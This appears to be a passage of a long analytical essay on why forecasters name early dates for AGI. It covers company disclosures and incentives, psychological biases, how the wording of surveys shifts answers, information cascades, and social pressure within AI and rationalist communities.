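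Anthropic's lawyers had to describe the same progress to investors, and they did so three times in just over two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and warned that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy, which concerns AI speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of ordinary progress into one. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

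Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The filing is therefore less specific than Amodei has been, though a careful lawyer would remove even a sincere date, since the company could be liable if it were wrong. A filing that contradicted Amodei would be more damaging to him, but each amendment brought it closer to what he had been saying. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the original filing that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

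In its S-1 filing, Anthropic seems to have toned down the danger of AI more than the speed of its progress. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the filing, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" but left out Amodei's percentages, and Mowshowitz thought the company had played the danger down quite a lot.

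Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Some investors may also see a warning that AI is about to speed up its own development as a reason to buy.

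Anthropic has also been accused of understating its progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of the company's August 2026 risk report and thought the public version made the acceleration look smaller than it was. METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that would bring extra safety obligations. A company that exaggerated at every opportunity would not have done this, though those obligations may have given Anthropic a reason to prefer the lower figure.

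A company's spending can be better evidence of its beliefs than its statements. Rijo reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure. It could not afford this if demand for AI stopped growing. But the commitments aren't specifically a bet on AGI by 2028, since ordinary business customers might use all of the computing power.

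In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic did not buy as much computing power as his most optimistic expectations would justify, because misjudging revenue growth by a single year could bankrupt it. That caution is consistent with believing his own dates, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of powerful AI by 2028 also thinks there is a 50% chance that it will come later, and would be foolish to stake the whole company on the earlier date.

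### Forecasters who invest in their own forecasts

People outside the companies can also make money from predicting early dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". At about the same time he founded an investment firm focused on AGI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that by August 2025 his fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had returned 47% after fees in the first half of that year. The fund had bought shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies and stakes in a few startups, including Anthropic.

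Aschenbrenner will lose money if he is badly wrong, which is some evidence that he means what he writes. But he also has a reason to keep making the forecast, because a famous forecast attracts clients, and fund managers usually earn more when they manage more money. He published the forecast and started his fund in the same period, so we can't tell from the timing whether the belief or the business came first.

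The fund's profits don't show that he is right about 2027 either. Chip and power companies gain when people build data centres, which may happen in 2025 even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2045. Sceptics can bet on their opinions too. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, disclosed bets against the AI companies Nvidia and Palantir in November 2025.

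Some people who named early dates have acted against their own financial interest. When Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he didn't know that it would when he refused. He already expected AGI within a few years, so money is a poor explanation for his prediction.

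### What an early date can cost

A founder who says a dangerous technology is coming soon gives people who want to stop her a statement they can use against her. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted this to him at a hearing on AI regulation in May 2023. Elon Musk also quoted it when he sued OpenAI and Altman in February 2024.

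Musk also argued in that lawsuit that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the case in June 2024 and filed another in federal court two months later. A company that benefits from saying AGI is near may therefore also have to argue in court that it hasn't arrived.

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of this kind of risk in its filing. It said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", as Ortutay quotes it. OpenAI may have to write similar warnings soon, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to go public in 2027. Its lawyers would then find it awkward to describe Altman's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

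Founders also risk their credibility, but the penalty for missing a date can be small. Musk said in December 2015 that Tesla's cars would be able to drive themselves completely in about two years. When Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee still rode in each car. Investors valued the company at about $1 trillion by then, though it had also sold millions of cars, which gave shareholders another reason to stay. A startup with no product would probably find it much harder to raise money again after missing its date.

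## The view that early dates come from ordinary errors of judgement

People can predict AGI too early even when they have nothing to gain from it. Psychologists have spent fifty years documenting the mistakes that honest, intelligent people make when they estimate a quantity or plan their work, and some of these mistakes could lead a forecaster to a date like 2028. Most of the experiments are good, but the evidence that their findings apply to AGI forecasts is much weaker, because hardly anyone has run them on people who make such forecasts.

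### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen. In the best-known demonstration, described in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They asked each person whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

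Anchoring has held up better than many famous findings in psychology. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues published the Many Labs project, which repeated a set of well-known experiments with more than 6,000 people. The effect appeared in all four of the project's anchoring questions, one of which was about the height of Mount Everest. Numbers that people merely happen to see nearby seem to have less effect. In 2020 David Shanks and colleagues tested whether such numbers changed people's estimates of prices and found almost no effect.

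Anchoring affects experts too. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents look round a real house and estimate its value, after giving them information that included one of several asking prices. The agents' average valuation was about $7,400 higher with the highest asking price than with the lowest, or 41% of the $18,000 difference between those prices. Few of the agents mentioned the asking price as something they had considered. If AGI forecasters were equally suggestible, showing half of them the year 2027 and the other half 2060 would leave the two groups' average predictions more than 13 years apart.

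AGI forecasters see many numbers that could anchor their estimates. The year 2027 is in the title of a famous scenario, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Round numbers may also act as anchors. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which AI researchers were asked how long it would take for machines to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do all human jobs. The median answers were 50, 100 and 200 years, and few of the researchers are likely to have calculated those figures.

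A friend's prediction could also be an anchor, but unlike the wheel's number, it may contain relevant information. If the friend works on AI, moving towards her date may be sensible. So if many people's predictions cluster around 2027, that doesn't show that they are anchored. To test for anchoring, we would need to show forecasters different dates at random and compare their answers, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment for AGI.

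The changing forecasts of Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, are some indirect evidence against a fixed anchor. At the start of 2026, his median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for their work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median to mid-2028, citing, among other reasons, newer measurements of what AI could do. In the group's November report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027.

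Kokotajlo was probably not fixated on 2027, since he had held a median of late 2029. But one of the changes he made in April depended on judgement. He had thought that an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person three years. He cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. No measurement determines the right number, so a familiar date could have influenced his choice without his noticing.

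### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own projects to finish sooner than similar projects have. In one of the classic experiments, published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students expected to take 34 days, and they took about 56. Even their average estimate of how long it would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, 49 days, was too low. Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted.

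In other experiments, Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud while making predictions. The participants mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned how long similar work had taken before. When the researchers made people connect their past experience with the new task, their predictions were no longer too optimistic. People predicting when somebody else would finish made more use of that person's past experience, and they overestimated how long the work would take.

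If the planning fallacy affects AGI forecasts as it does students' forecasts for their theses, the people building AGI should predict dates that are too early, and onlookers should predict dates that are accurate or too late. Todd found a similar pattern in forecasts of recent progress, with company leaders slightly too optimistic and nearly everyone else expecting slower progress than occurred. His rule of thumb was that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. The planning fallacy may not explain this pattern, since leaders also gain financially from optimism and know about unreleased models.

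The fallacy may also be too small to matter much. The students took 64% longer to finish their theses than they predicted. If OpenAI overruns by the same proportion, its automated AI researcher will arrive in the autumn of 2029 instead of March 2028. Large projects can overrun by far more than a thesis, but the fallacy alone is not a good enough reason to expect AGI as late as 2060. OpenAI also built its research intern on time, although that was a nearer and easier target.

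AGI also differs from a thesis in that several companies are trying to build it, and it will arrive when one of them succeeds. Suppose five companies all aim for 2028 and each, like the students, has a 30% chance of finishing on time. If their chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Real companies would probably get stuck on some of the same problems, so the figure should be lower. Still, the date they all predict could turn out to be right even if every company is too optimistic about its own plans.

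Explaining early dates by overoptimistic planning assumes that there is a plan. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguished progress that comes from money and hard work, which they called "grind", from progress that depends on insight. They thought people were quite good at predicting grind, at least when it was someone else's project, and bad at predicting insight. A forecaster who expects AGI from larger data centres is predicting grind, and needs to show that no new idea is necessary.

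One of their examples of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that dates from 1859. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved, and suggested that a solution was probably not close because the problem was so old. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The need for an insight is therefore a reason to be less certain about a date, and only a weak reason to move it later.

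### Why detailed scenarios seem likely

A detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail is another thing that could turn out to be false. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they tested it on 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both events do.

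In their more famous version, most participants thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", so the answer isn't necessarily a mistake. That objection applies less to the Soviet example, because those forecasters had to give numbers and each saw only one of the two events.

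*AI 2027* describes the future as a detailed sequence of events in which AI companies automate their own research. Suppose a reader thinks the story has five essential steps and gives each an 80% chance if the previous ones have happened. The whole story then has a 33% chance, but a reader who found every step convincing may think it much more likely than not.

Whatley and Agar (2025) use the term "horizon bias" for a related mistake, the habit of thinking that technological outcomes are closer than they are. They compare it to walkers on a long march who can see their destination and assume they have nearly arrived. They think the bias is strongest when someone presents a clear sequence of steps from the present to the predicted future. Their example is the cure for cancer, which politicians and scientists have been promising since the 1970s. They don't report an experiment of their own,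 and one could also pick examples of technologies that arrived sooner than people expected.

Some experimental evidence suggests that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the outcome it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. This effect could favour late dates for AGI as well as early ones. For example, a vivid account of a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could make a long delay seem more likely.

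A reader who corrects for this error should distinguish the chance of a whole scenario from the chance of AGI by a given date. The chance that everything in *AI 2027* happens is tiny, as it is for any story of that length. But AGI must be more likely to arrive by 2027 than to arrive in exactly that way, because there are other routes to it. The scenario's authors seem to have made this distinction, since their own median forecasts were later than the story's date.

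### Why forecasters get little chance to learn

People often learn to correct their mistakes if they repeatedly see them. Weather forecasters, for example, find out the next day whether it rained. Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed for years about how far to trust expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. They added that people can feel just as confident when neither condition holds.

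In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau had drawn up a longer list of conditions by comparing fields in which experts do well, such as weather forecasting and livestock judging, with fields in which they do badly, such as clinical psychology and stockbroking. Experts do better when tasks are repeated, when problems are predictable and can be broken into parts, and when they have feedback and objective ways to check their analysis. Armstrong and Sotala applied both sets of conditions to AI timelines. The only condition they found clearly in the forecasters' favour was that everybody expects some errors. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters can't learn from earlier arrivals, and those who predict it for 2045 may retire before they get feedback.

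They then looked at 95 predictions of human-level AI that experts and non-experts had made since 1950. Experts' predictions were often fifty years apart, and their dates didn't visibly differ from those of non-experts. When experts disagree that much, most of them must be badly wrong, but we can't tell from this whether the early or the late dates are wrong.

Forecasters can get more feedback by predicting smaller steps towards AGI. Some now do this regularly, but it has not helped much in choosing between early and late dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Forecasters who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree completely about how soon such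 scores will lead to AGI.

### How the wording changes the answer

People's predictions of when AGI will arrive depend on how the question is asked, which suggests that they don't have a settled belief about it. The evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

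They asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also more than sixty years in the group's two earlier surveys.

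Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) don't know why people answered differently about tasks and occupations, but their preprint offers several possible reasons. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks. People may have thought of occupations as involving more physical work, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The question about occupations also came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. The jobs people named were most often in computing and mathematics, so many of these computer scientists seem to have thought that work like their own would be especially hard to automate.

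A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. The researchers gave half the respondents a set of probabilities and asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become that likely. They gave the other half a set of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and asked how likely it was by then. The 50% chance came out 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Anchoring is one possible explanation, since people who saw "50 years" may have taken it as a hint about what was reasonable. Offering some respondents 2, 5 and 10 years instead could test this.

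In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that individual predictions vary so widely that they must on average be fairly inaccurate, but that this doesn't settle whether the group's combined judgement is any good. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers to the task and occupation questions. It expresses moderate confidence that this is an improvement, and much more confidence that reports should show the range of responses.

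AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The questions have stayed almost the same between surveys, so their wording is a poor explanation for why the predicted dates have moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the one for full automation 48 years earlier.

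But the wording of questions may contribute to early dates in interviews. The 2023 forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Without changing their minds, researchers might give a journalist the earlier year if asked how soon it could happen and the later year if asked when it would probably happen.

### Why other experts name late dates

Ordinary errors of judgement are a weak explanation for early dates because people who name late dates are prone to the same errors. They have also seen other people's numbers, and they get just as little feedback. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them said 81% and another quarter said 30%. AI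 solved one of the problems in September 2026. An error that everybody makes in the same way can't explain why these experts disagreed.

Some well-documented errors should make people predict AGI too late. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people who extend an exponential series by intuition grossly underestimate how fast it will grow. Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026 that the length of software task AI could complete was growing exponentially, doubling every four months. At that rate, a length of one hour would grow to 64 hours in two years. Someone who saw it grow from one hour to two in the first four months, and expected it to keep growing by an hour every four months, would predict seven hours.

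Anchoring can also make a forecast too late. A researcher who learned in 2015 that AGI was expected around 2050 might move her estimate only to 2040 when the evidence supported 2030. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest did, a difference with no obvious connection to any of these errors.

Of these errors, only the planning fallacy explains why one group of experts would predict earlier dates than another, and it doesn't quite match who predicts what. LeCun was building AI at Meta when he denied that larger language models would lead to human-level intelligence. Kokotajlo has predicted some of the earliest dates, but he is not building AGI and so has no project of his own to be optimistic about. He may have reached those dates from the evidence, or he may have kept some assumptions from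 colleagues and friends who expected AGI soon.

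## The view that AI communities keep each other's dates early

Most people who forecast AGI know others who do, through work, online forums or, around San Francisco, parties. Someone whose friends all expect AGI by 2030 may come to expect it too, or keep quiet about her doubts. This doesn't require dishonesty, and it could affect people with no money at stake.

### Laboratories, forums and house parties

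These communities overlap a great deal. They include researchers at the leading AI companies and the rationalists, who try to improve their reasoning and whose main forum is LessWrong. They also include many effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with limited money and time.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) treat the people in these groups who worry about AI as a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the books it recommends, takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading research on the community's forums. Such a student would hear about AGI at every stage from people who had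 taken much the same path.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. But they studied how the community sustains itself, so their findings don't show whether membership leads a person to predict AGI sooner, or by how many years.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that nearly every AI safety researcher in the San Francisco area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Many also share a funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

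A shared funder could discourage dissent, but Open Philanthropy has also rewarded it. In 2023 it gave a $50,000 first prize to an essay in which Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that low interest rates showed that financial markets did not expect AGI soon.

The best evidence about the companies comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could automate AI research. Those at the companies said they regularly discussed the idea at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One doctoral student said that raising it in universities could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also tended to say that their colleagues shared their views.

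We would see this if workplaces shaped people's dates, but also if "deep believers" left universities for the companies, as some participants said they do. A former company researcher offered a third explanation, that people inside had repeatedly seen arguments against fast progress turn out to be false. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed, ten of whom came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are useful testimony about what researchers feel free to say at work, but they don't show how common each view is.

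*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who had never heard of certain standard terms from safety research were notably less worried about a catastrophe. Perhaps reading the research persuades people, or perhaps people who find it unpersuasive stop reading before they learn the terms. People may also pick up both the terms and the worry from friends. This survey alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and its questions were mainly about danger, not about when AGI would arrive.

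### "The AI Timelines Scam"

The most discussed accusation came from Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In "The AI Timelines Scam", published in July 2019, she argued that social and political pressures were making people predict AGI too early.

She argues first that people raise money more easily when they promise quick results. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulation of the human brain within ten years, and the European Union later backed his Human Brain Project with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The project ended in 2023 without producing the simulation.

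Fear of a rival can also attract money. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers. The project cost about $400 million and largely failed, but by then American researchers had used it to argue for more funding of their own. Taylor had heard a similar argument from people who worried about AI. They reasoned that somebody careless would soon build AGI, so careful people had to build it first.

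She also complained about secrecy. People told her they had to discuss AGI strategy in private so that others would not get dangerous ideas. This secrecy also kept outsiders from checking whether the strategy, or the date it was based on, made sense.

Finally, Taylor accused AI researchers of punishing critics. They had shunned Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked their methods in 1965, and she thought they were now treating Gary Marcus, a psychologist who criticises deep learning, similarly. Yann LeCun had told Marcus to stop making a career of criticising the technique without proposing practical alternatives. If researchers listen only to critics who have their own plan for building AGI, they will never hear from anyone who thinks no existing plan will work.

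This last part of Taylor's argument was the weakest. She had quoted a reply to Marcus by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who wrote in the comments that she had taken it slightly out of context. He was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus. LeCun was also telling the public at the time that truly intelligent machines were very far off. Taylor added a note that such norms could protect early dates even if the people enforcing them didn't believe in those dates. That is possible, but her examples don't show it.

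### The replies to Taylor

Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped write *AI 2027*, objected to the word "scam". He argued that people who honestly report their conclusions, unaware that their reasoning is biased, have not tried to cheat anyone. Taylor replied that she didn't know how aware the investment fraudster Bernie Madoff had been that he was lying, but that he had still run a pyramid scheme.

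Her answer is reasonable if we only care about the harm, but the difference between lying and bias matters when we look for evidence. Private messages might expose a liar, but a biased forecaster would give the same date in private as in public. To detect bias, we would have to compare the forecaster's date with those of people who know the same facts but have different friends.

Alexander also pointed out that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, while many of the people Taylor criticised were professors, and that neither group was selling shares. Another commenter replied that nonprofits and universities also benefit when people think a new technology is dangerous, because more people then ask for their advice. That incentive better explains why they would call AI important than why they would call it imminent, although donors probably do give more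 readily in an emergency.

His broadest objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about the pressures to predict AGI too late. Taylor did not think she could have written one. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating. Interviews by Field and colleagues provide a little evidence on this, and in them it was academics who felt uncomfortable about taking rapid progress seriously.

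The essay has turned out to be a poor guide to AI. One commenter, who worried in 2019 that inflated expectations of AI would end in a crash, wrote six years later that AI's promoters, whatever their incentives, had been right that people were underrating it. The pressures Taylor described may still have existed, but if so, they pushed people towards a view that was closer to the truth than the sceptics' view.

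### Secrecy as a reason for belief

Taylor's essay opens with an unnamed organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. It also said that many of its reasons were secret, because publishing them would help somebody build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. A reader guessed that she meant MIRI, which had announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default.

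People can keep their reasons secret in good faith. In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission to avoid helping Germany, and they had good secret reasons for thinking a bomb possible. But an outsider could not have told them apart from physicists who were bluffing.

As a partial remedy, one commenter suggested that a forecaster publish her full range of probabilities and say how much of it rests on arguments she won't share. A reader who doesn't trust her could then discount that part and keep the rest.

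Another remedy is to let a trusted outsider see the evidence, as Anthropic did when it let METR read its unredacted risk report. This only helps people who trust METR, and Transformer points out that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies.

Employees of AI companies can have a lot of influence over their friends' AGI predictions because they may have seen secret evidence. Suppose an engineer tells her friends that AGI now seems likely in 2028. She may have spent the week with an unreleased model, or she may be repeating what her manager said. Her friends can't ask which, so the sensible ones will move their own predictions some way towards 2028 in either case.

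### Deference and information cascades

Deference means adopting a view because better-informed people hold it, and it is often wise. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how deference can lead a whole group to the wrong answer even if every member reasons correctly.

Suppose people predict, one after another, whether AGI will come early or late. Each has a private clue with a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. Each hears all the previous answers but not the clues behind them. Anyone who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin.

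The first person follows her clue and says "early". If the second person's clue also points to early, he agrees. If it points to late, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also says "early". The third person has then heard "early" twice. Even if her own clue points to late, there is about a 57% chance that early is right, so she says "early" whatever her clue is. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position as she was. He and everyone after him also say "early", which is called an information cascade.

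The first two people start a cascade on the right answer 59.5% of the time and on the wrong answer 19.5% of the time. In the other 21% of cases they disagree and the next two people start over. About 25% of cascades (19.5 out of 79) are therefore wrong. The hundredth person is right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she had ignored everybody else. If the first eleven people had shown each other their clues and gone with the majority, they would have been right 92% of the time.

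People do behave somewhat like this in laboratories. In an experiment Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published in 1997, participants guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they could have. Jacob Goeree and colleagues ran longer sequences in 2007 and found that people often broke a cascade by following their own clue, which helped the group recover from mistakes.

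AGI forecasters fit the model only partly, because they reveal more than "early" or "late". They publish their reasons, which is like showing each other their clues, and they give numbers. If the first person in the example had said "70% early", the second would have said 84% if his clue agreed with hers and 50% if it didn't. The third person could then have worked out the second person's clue from his answer, and no information would have been lost. Forecasters can also change their minds after hearing other people, whereas people in the model answer only once.

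Deference can still mislead them if they lose track of where an opinion came from. Suppose one researcher has evidence that makes early AGI 70% likely, and two of her friends adopt her view without any evidence of their own. A newcomer who treats the three as independent witnesses will conclude that early AGI is 93% likely, when the evidence supports only 70%. This mistake is easy to make in a small community, where people often hear the same argument from several friends.

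Experiments on other subjects suggest that the way people in a group are connected affects whether sharing estimates makes the group more accurate. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions several times. When the students could see each other's estimates, the estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that seeing other people's estimates made groups more accurate if everyone was equally well connected. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

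AI forecasting probably resembles the second kind of network, since a few forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, have far more readers than any others. On this evidence, a lot depends on whether those few forecasts are right.

### Friendship, status and the cost of dissent

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere gives some of the most detailed testimony about social pressure. He was writing mainly about the danger of AI, but much of what he describes could also affect predictions of when AGI will arrive.

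Sempere noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco area often came to see AI as more dangerous. He suspected that leading members of the community there treated early dates and high risk as the rational view, and that this gave newcomers a social reason to be persuaded. He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people, and thought that removing people from their normal lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, true or false. He also felt pressure in his own circle to accept a popular argument against a method that gave lower estimates of the risk, though he would rather have given some weight to both the argument and the method.

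His best argument is that people who find the case for AI risk convincing may spend years improving it, while people who find it silly go and do something else. Without any pressure on anyone, a newcomer will therefore find many polished arguments on one side and a few hasty ones on the other, even if the truth lies in the middle. Sempere and his fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents.

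One commenter replied that rationalists search for flaws in their own arguments much more than apologists do, and that after years of debate there were few important arguments left to find. He also thought the rest of society put more pressure on people in the opposite direction. The idea of AI overthrowing humanity had sounded very weird to him, and he had needed friends to discuss it with before he could weigh it properly. Both men were reporting their own experience, and the same move to San Francisco could have helped one of them think more freely while pressuring the other to agree.

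As a compromise, another commenter deferred partly to people who know a lot about AI, then lowered the resulting estimate to allow for the kind of problems Sempere describes. The commenter arrived at about a 5% chance of catastrophe this century, but noticed that lowering estimates this way could encourage people in the San Francisco area to give more extreme numbers, much as investors who discount founders' dates give founders a reason to exaggerate.

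Sempere himself gave a 40% chance that building advanced AI that seeks power would become possible and affordable by 2070. After the next three years of progress, that seems much too low. He may have been right about the social pressure but corrected for it too strongly.

Measurements of the effect Sempere describes are hard to find. A good study would record people's AGI dates before and after they moved to San Francisco or joined an AI company, and compare them with those of similar people who stayed away, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest experiment is again about danger rather than dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which reported its results in 2024, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of paid discussion. By the end, the worried group's median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics'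 was still about 0.1%. Arguments alone evidently did little to bring them together. But the participants weren't choosing their friends or employers, which is where Sempere would expect the pressure to come from.

People inside the community can also misjudge what its members think. In mid-2025, a writer who had joined the rationalists in 2011 proposed on LessWrong that they reconsider their focus on doom if little had changed by 2028. Another member replied that most people he knew with fairly early dates thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. The writer said he hadn't known this, because nearly everything he heard was about AGI in the next few years.

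*AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* have spread much further than forecasts of later dates, partly because a forecast of 2027 gives people more reason to act now. A community can therefore sound as if it expects AGI in two years when most of its members expect it in ten. People who defer to what they hear will then expect AGI sooner than the community they think they are deferring to.

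People may also give earlier dates for AGI in informal talk than in careful forecasts. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, complained that people are drawn to discussing timelines because it feels like a game. One commenter defended the formal models, saying they sometimes gave later dates than "the vibes coming out of the AI companies and Bay Area house parties". Nobody has recorded the dates people mention at parties, so this is only an impression, but it suggests that forecasting can restrain a community's excitement as well as add to it.

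### What groups do after a missed date

One reader of the 2025 LessWrong post recommended *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group of followers of Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and predicted that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them. The psychologists and their assistants joined the group under false pretences to see what would happen when the flood didn't come.

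*When Prophecy Fails* reported that after a predicted flood didn't come, the members who had waited together became more committed and began to seek converts, though they had previously avoided publicity. Some had given up jobs and possessions, so admitting a mistake would have been very painful, and each new convert would have seemed a sign that they were right. Some people expect AGI forecasters to behave the same way and recruit harder after a missed date.

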